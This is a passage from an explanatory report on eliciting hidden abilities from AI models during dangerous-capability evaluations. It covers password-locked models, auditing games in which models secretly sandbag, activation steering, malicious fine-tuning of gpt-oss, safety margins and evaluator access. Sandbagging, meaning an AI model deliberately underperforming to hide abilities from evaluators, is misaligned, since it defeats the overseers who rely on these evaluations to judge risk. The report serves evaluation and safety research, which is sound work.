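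A locked model hides an ability only because researchers trained it to. It is useful even if no ordinary model ever sandbags, because it can stand in for any model with an ability that no known prompt brings out. Greenblatt and colleagues used locked models in 2024 because researchers knew of too few natural elicitation failures to study them systematically.

The password also gives researchers a ceiling, so they can score a method by the share of the hidden performance it recovers:

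$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{after elicitation} - \text{locked}}{\text{with password} - \text{locked}}.$$

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the gap. This fraction resembles PGR, but its baseline is the model's own locked score instead of a weak supervisor's score.

### How to lock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues began with a strong model and a much weaker one. They usually fine-tuned the strong model to be as good as possible at the task, and they trained the weak model to imitate it so that the weak model would at least make a proper attempt. They then trained the strong model to give the strong answer when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answer, including any mistakes, when it didn't.

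The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In four out of five of the weak examples the prompt contained some other phrase, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", which taught the model to respond only to the right one. The researchers kept separate problems for locking, elicitation and final testing. They used five tasks:

| Task | Locked model | Source of the poor answers | Source of good demonstrations |
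|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |
| Applying a series of simple functions | Very small models | A rule that skips half the functions | Correct outputs |

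These models were small even by 2024 standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Later experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model support their main finding.

### What a good demonstration can do

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program gives the model more information than a single answer letter and is harder to memorise.

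The exception was explaining mistakes in programs, where training on the reference explanations never matched the score the model got with the password. Those explanations seem to have been hard for the model to imitate, because demonstrations written by the strong model itself closed most of the gap. An evaluator who has biologists write out plans in their own style could face the same problem, even if the plans are correct.

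The training also carried over between subjects. When the researchers demonstrated only one area of mathematics, or only one level of difficulty, the model also recovered on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one helped unlock the other. Training carried over even when each subject had its own password, although on MMLU this depended on the subject.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that demonstrations of one task do not always restore a model's performance on another. In this study by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team built models that secretly underperformed and another team tried to catch them. Two of the models were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises in cybersecurity. A single demonstration by a stronger model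 fully restored either model's performance on the task demonstrated. Demonstrations of most other tasks also helped Cedar, but did almost nothing for Oak on the cybersecurity exercises.

A plausible reason is that Oak was already trying on the other tasks, so training on them had no underperformance to correct. The same should hold for a model that isn't deliberately hiding abilities. If it gives up too early on every task, an evaluator can correct this with harmless examples, but correcting a habit that appears only on hazardous tasks may require demonstrations of those tasks.

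Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved, and most scores got worse. Some earlier studies had succeeded with such training, often using examples much closer to the evaluation. Clymer's argument for testing a helpful-only model relies on training that rewards the model for doing tasks well, and this result suggests that removing refusals is a poor substitute for that training.

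Taylor and colleagues also trained models that had no lock, and some of them improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions from a single demonstration. These gains complicated the work of the team trying to identify the locked models, but they may be the study's most useful result for evaluators of honest models, because they show that one good example can partly close an ordinary model's elicitation gap.

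### When the demonstrator is weaker than the model

All of these successes depended on demonstrations from a capable model. The programming demonstrations came from GPT-4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and from a version of Claude Opus 4 for Llama. The developer of a new frontier model may have no stronger model to produce such demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by replacing the good demonstrations with ones from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models then performed better than Llama 7B, but often far worse than they could with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not bring them up to that level.

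This result extends weak-to-strong generalization from short answers to whole programs and mathematical solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models outperformed their teacher, Llama 7B, because its errors were too hard to copy in full. The models still copied enough of those errors to hurt their performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether accuracy peaked partway through training with demonstrators of intermediate quality. They found a peak only in mathematics, and it was small, so stopping early would have made little difference, although it could have helped in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

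The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the same very weak model they had already learned to imitate. This should have changed nothing, but accuracy rose a little on two of four tasks. Some locks seem to loosen under almost any further training, so part of the improvement from Llama 7B's weak demonstrations could come from a fragile lock. The effect was much too small to explain the results with good demonstrations.

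According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic assessed Claude 3 in 2024 for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and elicited these abilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was worse at these tasks, Claude 3 may have learned to perform somewhat better than its predecessor but well below its own best. They say this weakens the conclusions one can draw from such an evaluation.

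The criticism seems right, but it doesn't show whether or by how much Anthropic underestimated Claude 3's abilities. Nobody had locked Claude 3, so its ordinary prompted performance may already have been close to its best. An evaluator can also test a model before and after fine-tuning and use the higher score, in case fine-tuning makes performance worse. This would still miss any ability that neither the prompt nor the weak demonstrations bring out.

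### Reinforcement learning needs some success to start from

An evaluator who can't produce good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise good answers. One method Greenblatt and colleagues used was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 640 attempts and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, breaking ties at random.

The method depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at first. If 10% of its attempts are correct, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, a round has a 47% chance of producing any correct answers, and a single correct answer would go into training alongside 63 wrong ones. At one in 100,000, all 50 rounds together would probably produce none.

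Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden ability in writing programs and explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. Results in mathematics were worse because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever solved a problem correctly. Reinforcement learning could not recover the ability of a model locked to produce random text.

Fabien Roger reported a similar failure in an earlier post, *Password-locked models*. Roger trained four small models to add only the first six numbers in a sum unless the prompt contained a password. Reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy on longer sums, though Roger thought that more training or greater expertise might have solved the task. In a second test, the models had to write product reviews that a classifier would rate highly. They soon reached top ratings, but often with generic phrases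 such as "excellent product", so high scores did not require informative reviews.

Better algorithms do not necessarily help when a model never earns a reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small Qwen model a puzzle with ten paths, each ten points long, leading out from a central point. The model had to name the path that led to a given destination, and it never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods meant to reward partial progress or encourage more varied attempts. All four methods worked on a version with three short paths, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

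Mixing in puzzles with five paths of five points eventually let the model solve the hard ones, with no change to the algorithm. But puzzles with only two paths did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then stop. Puzzles with very short paths did not help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. So an evaluator who adds easier tasks has to choose ones that require the same strategy as the hard task. Even then, success would not prove that the model already had the ability, because it may have learned to search during training.

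For a hazardous task, the evaluator should record how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. If it never succeeded, a flat training curve is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. Weak demonstrations can help in this case. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a short round of fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of intermediate quality, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached high accuracy in fewer steps. The demonstrations only had to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. Fine-tuning on them worked best when stopped earlier than the model's accuracy at that stage would have suggested.

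This remedy still needs reliable grades. In a further test on programming, the researchers replaced the check for correct programs with GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of the answers. Learning was faster at first, but performance eventually fell because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

### How other methods compare

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation, the hardest case. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

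Where prompting ranks depends on how well the researchers locked the model. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, and they warn that this makes the models a poor test of prompting. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar to match a weaker model's probabilities for each word, and prompting became very unreliable. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, improved honest models more than they improved Cedar, and different honest models responded to different prompts. This is also discouraging for evaluators of ordinary models, because a prompt that works well on last year's model may do little for the new one.

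Le and colleagues have since revised the earlier conclusion about steering. Earlier attempts shifted the activations by a fixed amount in some direction. Their method, reference-grafting, finds the direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one and sets the activations along that direction to their unlocked value. In one small Qwen model, the locked value was −28 and the unlocked value was 68. Performance stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way to the unlocked value and then rose sharply, so a smaller shift would have appeared to do nothing.

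Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third. On code generation, it worked for models that specialise in code but was fragile on a general-purpose one.

The method needs examples of the model in its unlocked state, but it doesn't need correct answers or changes to the model's weights. Le and colleagues got these examples by using the password. The examples can come from a harmless subject, since a direction found on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge in a multiple-choice test. But an evaluator whose model has never performed at full ability on any comparable task has no such examples. For an ability that no known prompt brings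 out, the result mainly shows that earlier failures of steering were not good evidence against it.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary models

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. In most of these experiments, researchers had trained the model on good answers to the task, so good answers remained prominent in the model even when it was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that recovery could take many more demonstrations when good answers are less prominent. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about accidental underperformance.

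Reinforcement learning may have had a similar advantage. The weak models had learned to imitate the strong ones, so their poor answers still contained some useful attempts. An ordinary model that approaches a task in the wrong way might produce none.

Accidental underperformance could also be easier to fix. In a post about the 2024 paper, Roger and Greenblatt point out that training an ordinary model to be useful in a few areas tends to make it useful in many others. They regard locked models as a sanity check for elicitation methods that might be too harsh or too lenient. It seems reasonable to distrust a method that fails on a simple lock, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on an ordinary model.

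The toy task gives some idea of how much the method of hiding an ability matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to a row of four digits. They locked some by fine-tuning a finished model and trained others from scratch with the lock in place. Those locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. The amount of data was still small, which is reassuring, but nobody knows whether the ratio would be similar for a large language model.

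Le and colleagues found further evidence that locks differ. The direction that unlocked a fine-tuned model was almost unrelated to the one that restored a model prompted to answer wrongly, and neither direction worked on the other model. If two artificial ways of hiding the same ability differ this much, an evaluator should not assume that a natural failure resembles either.

A locked model can sometimes score higher than it does with its password. Training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Cedar also scored higher after training on a demonstration than with its password. Taylor and colleagues chose the stage of training that gave the highest score on the evaluation itself, which would inflate the results somewhat. The locking process may also have damaged the models, or the demonstration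 may have taught them something new. In noughts and crosses, where the opponent always made the same replies, a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had been shown.

These tests also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not those a model gains from tools, a scaffold or extensive further training. Elicitation could raise a locked model's score to the level it reaches with the password and still fall well short of what an attacker could get from the same model with a command line, a good scaffold and a large token budget.

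## How evaluators search for the maximum, and when they stop

A real model has no password that unlocks its best performance, so evaluators have to try several elicitation methods, keep whatever raises the score, and stop when they decide more effort isn't worthwhile. They usually test a version that doesn't refuse and give it tools, a scaffold, and more computation. Sometimes they also fine-tune it on expert data.

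### Getting past refusals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) describes tests for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic tested several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), including an early helpful-only one. Refusals tended to lower scores in the automated tests about known weapons and in red teaming, where experts try to get hazardous help from the model, so Anthropic took several of these scores from the helpful-only snapshot. Most human testers also had access to extended thinking, web search and research tools.

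The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the hazardous tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The red teamers also found that the model made overoptimistic plans and errors of scale, and Anthropic suspects that these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. Removing refusals can apparently weaken a model's judgement. METR's guidelines allow for this by requiring evaluators with several versions of a model to report the one that scores highest.

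OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the public model's refusals in its laboratory knowledge results but also gives a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI based its thresholds for concern on how well experts did.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
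| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the verdict only for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work. The two scores on that test differ by 16 of its 60 questions. If GPT-6 Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold.

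OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment accounts only for refusals. A wrong answer that a better prompt would have corrected still counts as wrong. The adjusted score also rises when a model refuses more, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than greater ability. For tests of its higher, Critical level, it reports results from a helpful-only version instead.

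### Tools, scaffolds and extra computation

In 2024, METR measured how much an evaluator's work added to what the developer had already done. It gave agents 195 moderately easy tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering questions that required web research. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are long out of date, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 that learned from 8,947 human ratings to score an agent's possible next actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one with the highest score. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

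In METR's 2024 work, OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and METR's own additions made less. *Frontier Lag* cites this work for the claim that elicitation makes a much bigger difference than the model version, but the measurements don't support that claim.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The measured gains may be too large, because METR chose tasks that agents of the time could sometimes do, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The gains may also understate what an evaluator could achieve on dangerous tasks, because most of the tasks tested were not dangerous and OpenAI may have done less to improve performance on dangerous ones.

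The success rates also stopped rising by 500,000 tokens per task, the most that METR allowed. But in 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on cybersecurity exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, 100 times METR's limit. A plateau found on one generation of models is evidently a poor guide to the token budget the next generation needs.

Some additions make agents worse. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold running the same model. Seemingly minor software changes can also affect results. Anthropic's card reports an update to the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, made so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to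 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but an evaluator who saw only one pair of scores might have drawn a conclusion from it.

UK AISI wrote its 2025 protocol because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. The protocol is a checklist for running elicitation as an experiment. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check that no test answers have leaked into the training data. They look for egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report methods that failed so colleagues don't repeat them.

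The checklist makes a gain easier to believe and reproduce, but it doesn't specify which prompt to try next. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". When Anthropic had its own science fellows try to get hazardous help from Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that produced useful answers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

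A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. OpenAI simulated this attacker with its own reinforcement learning system, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models at its highest reasoning effort. It first trained the model not to refuse, then tried to maximise the model's ability in biology and in cybersecurity.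 It left out AI self-improvement, its third category of risk, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

For biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public question sets, OpenAI's internal biology data and general browsing tasks. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

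The tuned gpt-oss scored substantially higher on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable, but it was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. The main comparison was with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of risk. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

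For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, giving it a command line and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test, where the tuned model did slightly better than the original, but within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on that test. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, though today's models can take over much harder networks unaided.

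The researchers say the gain was small because the original model never refused these exercises and had little use for the browser. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. METR would count some of these failures as spurious, since a better scaffold or a little training might fix them. Wallace and colleagues concluded instead that cybersecurity training had little left to add, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere.

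### Why majority voting added nothing

The team also tried using more computation on each question. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model answered each question many times and the researchers kept the most common answer. This didn't raise the score.

Voting makes a model more consistent, which helps only on questions where its most common answer is already right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. With a single attempt at each question, it scores 50% on average. With enough votes, it gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so it still scores 50%. Something similar may have happened here, although Wallace and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on each question.

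Repeated attempts help more when success is easy to recognize, because only one attempt has to succeed. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on professional capture-the-flag exercises and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker looking for weaknesses in published code could make that many attempts, but on a live network hundreds of failures would probably attract attention. Having the model choose the best of several possible actions at each step helped only slightly, and copying the successful attempts of a precursor to o3 did not help.

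### Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals

Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that it would add little to what attackers could already do with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored higher than all three, though often only slightly. For example, it matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and any difference between it and the three models on long written answers about biological threats was within the noise.

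Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and so underestimated the worst those models could do. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's argument that the release would add little risk.

But the same comparison can't establish whether the total risk is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues point out that if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step. Judging the total risk depends on how close OpenAI came to gpt-oss's maximum capability. The team lists reasons it may have fallen short, including small training sets and the simple scaffolds. The cybersecurity data, for instance, had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of unknown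 flaws in real software.

### Where the training signal came from

None of the training that Wallace and colleagues describe is weak-to-strong. In cybersecurity, a program could check the flag. In biology, much of the training data was questions with known answers, some of which took considerable expertise to write. The demonstrations for copying came from a precursor to o3, and the researchers kept only the successful ones.

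The protocol exercises get around a shortage of expert labels. Finding an error in a laboratory protocol can require years of experience, but whoever inserts the error knows where it is. A model can therefore produce labelled exercises that it might not be able to solve. The labels won't be perfect, because a protocol taken from the internet may contain other mistakes, or the inserted change may be harmless. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than the ones people really make. Still, evaluators could try this method on other tasks before settling for weak labels. It is less useful for judging new threat ideas, because nobody has a set of ideas known to work into which errors could be inserted.

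METR's reward model learned from people's opinions about which action an agent should take next. This came closer to using weak labels, because those people could not always have known which action would succeed. But METR didn't report how accurate the ratings were, and the reward model was one of several changes that together brought an uncertain gain of 8 points, so the study is little evidence for or against learning from weak labels.

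OpenAI sensibly chose training tasks on which it could get reliable labels, so it isn't surprising that checkable rewards and expert data accounted for most of the result. This doesn't show that weak labels would have failed, because Wallace and colleagues did not test them on the tasks where evaluators would need them.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

When fine-tuning raises a score, evaluators can't tell from the final score alone whether the model already had the ability or just learned it. An attacker with a few examples and little computing power could bring out an existing ability, but would need much more data to teach the model a new one.

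*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes telling them apart by how much information the model takes from its training labels. Before training on each example, the model predicts the label. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$, the cost is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and an even guess between two answers costs one bit. Write $\ell_i$ for the cost of the $i$-th of $n$ labels and $L$ for the fully trained model's average cost on new questions. The excess description length, or EDL, is

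$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bits. If it gets there after a single example, the EDL is 0.9 bits. If its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 450 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the model absorbed 500 times as much information. Training on random labels gives an EDL near zero, because the labels contain nothing that helps with new questions.

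*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, and concludes that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. A few bits from one example were often enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result from limiting how much of the model could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text, so training them can hardly have added much new knowledge.

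If a model does well after very little training, it probably already had most of what the task required. But some abilities are simple enough to learn from one example, like the memorised moves that beat a noughts-and-crosses opponent who always made the same replies. A model may also improve early only because it has learned the expected answer format. *Excess Description Length* describes this as a brief effect at the start of training, separate from acquiring the ability.

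EDL is a total over all training examples, so a skill that few of them require adds little to it. For example, a model could learn a crucial step of a hazardous task with almost no effect on EDL if only one question in a hundred requires that step.

Slow learning is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the examples may be hard for it to imitate, as the reference explanations of programming mistakes were for Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. Weak labels add a further problem because the EDL calculation uses them for both training and testing. A low EDL might mean only that the model already knew what the experts would say.

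*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that are truly ignorant of hazardous material because their developers filtered it out of the pretraining data. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to undo it, and was more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after pretraining. By comparison, one good demonstration was often enough to restore a locked model's ability. This gap is wide enough for an evaluator to recognise the extreme cases, but many real results will fall between them.

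*Deep Ignorance* also cautions that 300 million tokens is not much training, and that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. Good data may be the greater obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, but the attacker OpenAI imagined could afford that. For such a threat, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it, so an evaluator should count both.

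Milder filtering seems to have less effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. Wallace and colleagues think restoring the filtered documents might still improve gpt-oss more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

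### Adding a safety margin

OpenAI says its tests of GPT-6 Astra give a lower bound on what the model can do, and that other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. Small shortfalls can also compound. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine separate choices, such as the prompt and the tools, that each achieve 95% of their potential, which leaves only 63% when multiplied together. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice one good choice often makes up for a bad one.

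Developers need to know whether a model might be above a threshold, so they add a margin to the measured score. If $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the level at which the model would need stronger safeguards, the developer checks whether

$$s + m < \tau.$$

The margin $m$ has to cover elicitation methods that the evaluator missed and those that others will invent before the next round of tests. It also has to allow for scores that are too low by chance, which can happen when a test is small. METR made its 2024 measurements partly to find out how large such a margin should be.

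Whether a safety margin is large enough depends on how much elicitation the evaluator and the developer have already done. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 30%, adding a margin of 8 points, the size of the gain from METR's improvements, gives 38%, so the model stays below the threshold and passes. But the same margin would have been too small for an evaluator who had tested only the raw version of GPT-4. That version scored 5%, so the evaluator would have predicted 13%, while OpenAI's ordinary post-training was enough to reach 30%. A margin can make up for small omissions but not for skipping basic elicitation, which is why METR's guidelines require at least some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools.

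A score of zero is especially hard to handle in this way because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Hints can help. On OpenAI's simulated networks, models that had failed completely made progress once they had hints. An evaluator can record how much help a model needs and track whether that amount falls from one version to the next.

### When to stop

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators work on the practice tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with every other major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. Then they run the final test, read every attempt that fell short and explain why it failed.

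At the end, evaluators sign two declarations: that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR recommends checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the model's projected ability with what it turns out to do. Evaluators can also test the whole procedure on an older model whose abilities they know, or on a password-locked one.

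METR lists several warning signs that the search has gone wrong. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the evaluators may have tailored the agent too closely to the practice set. If it fails many easy tasks, they may not have elicited its capabilities properly. And if the score drops after they exclude some runs as faulty, they may have chosen which runs to exclude to make the model look safer.

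This rule is useful because other people can check whether an evaluator followed it. But it doesn't specify how much time or money to spend, and five is an arbitrary number. A team might fix the five biggest problems in a week and stop, even if the sixth greatly limited the model's performance. The declarations offer some protection, but a team that lacks ideas can sincerely say that it knows of no easy improvement.

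The rule also assumes that evaluators can recognise a failure. In cybersecurity, they can usually see which attempts failed and look for the reason. When a few experts judge untested biological ideas, a good idea that they reject looks like a model failure, and the evaluators may try to correct something the model got right. Waiting for the scores to level off doesn't solve this, since scores can level off because of the graders' limited judgement even when the model is capable of more.

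Evaluators can also decide when to stop by comparing themselves with the people they stand in for. In the Redwood Research post, Clymer argues that a red team gives an upper bound on misuse if it is more capable than the attackers who matter. A large team of full-time specialists is probably more capable than a lone terrorist, even if the whole open-source community would get more out of the model than either. The developer can then stop before reaching the model's true maximum, but only if it keeps the weights secure, repeats the tests as methods improve, and adds safeguards if necessary. Once it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't act on the results, so its initial safety margin has to cover everything that people will later learn to do with the model.

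### What outside evaluators have the access and time to try

Outside evaluators usually have fewer search methods and less time than the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read the answers, sometimes including the model's written reasoning or answers from a helpful-only version. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them change the internal activations and the training objective.

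Most of the methods that could help with weak labels need more than black-box access, as the table shows.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools and repeated attempts | Answers to prompts | Black-box |
| Training on weak labels or easy questions | Fine-tuning on their own data | Grey-box |
| Internal coherence maximization | Probabilities of answers, and fine-tuning | Grey-box |
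| Probes such as contrast-consistent search | A view of the activations | Grey-box |
| Confidence loss | A custom training objective | White-box |
| Reference-grafting | Control of the activations | White-box |

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators often get only black-box access. A team asked to judge a model's untested biological ideas may therefore be unable to try weak-to-strong training. Developers have reason to be cautious about access, because a version fine-tuned for a hazardous task could leak and detailed access can reveal trade secrets. They can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface.

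Time is often just as limited. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but lack time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. It would be hard in that time to have experts label a few hundred difficult questions and then train on their answers. Longer access also has drawbacks, because the developer may delay the release or keep changing the model while the outsiders test an older version.

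Besides state-of-the-art elicitation, the code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It doesn't define these terms. Charnock and colleagues propose that they correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which give evaluators progressively more information about the model. If regulators accepted that reading, a company claiming to provide state-of-the-art access would have to let outsiders fine-tune its model.

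Outsiders could also do more in the same time if they knew what the developer had already tried. Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing internal results, evaluation methods and, at the highest level, full reports and transcripts. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. This check could have revealed a large discrepancy, but it wouldn't have shown which prompts and scaffolds OpenAI had used or how much they had raised the score.

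## From the model's best score to uplift for an attacker

Even if an evaluator has enough time and access to bring out nearly everything a model can do, the resulting score doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. That also depends on who the attacker is, what they could do without the model, and how much of the model's ability they can bring out themselves.

### Uplift as a difference

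Write $a$ for a stated kind of person, such as a novice working alone, who attempts a particular task. The model's uplift for that person is

$$U_a = P_a(\text{success} \mid \text{model and other resources}) - P_a(\text{success} \mid \text{other resources}).$$

The other resources are those the person would have without the model, such as search engines, textbooks, videos and ordinary software. Evaluators have to state which kind of person they mean, because a model that greatly improves a novice's chances of success may add little to a specialist's.

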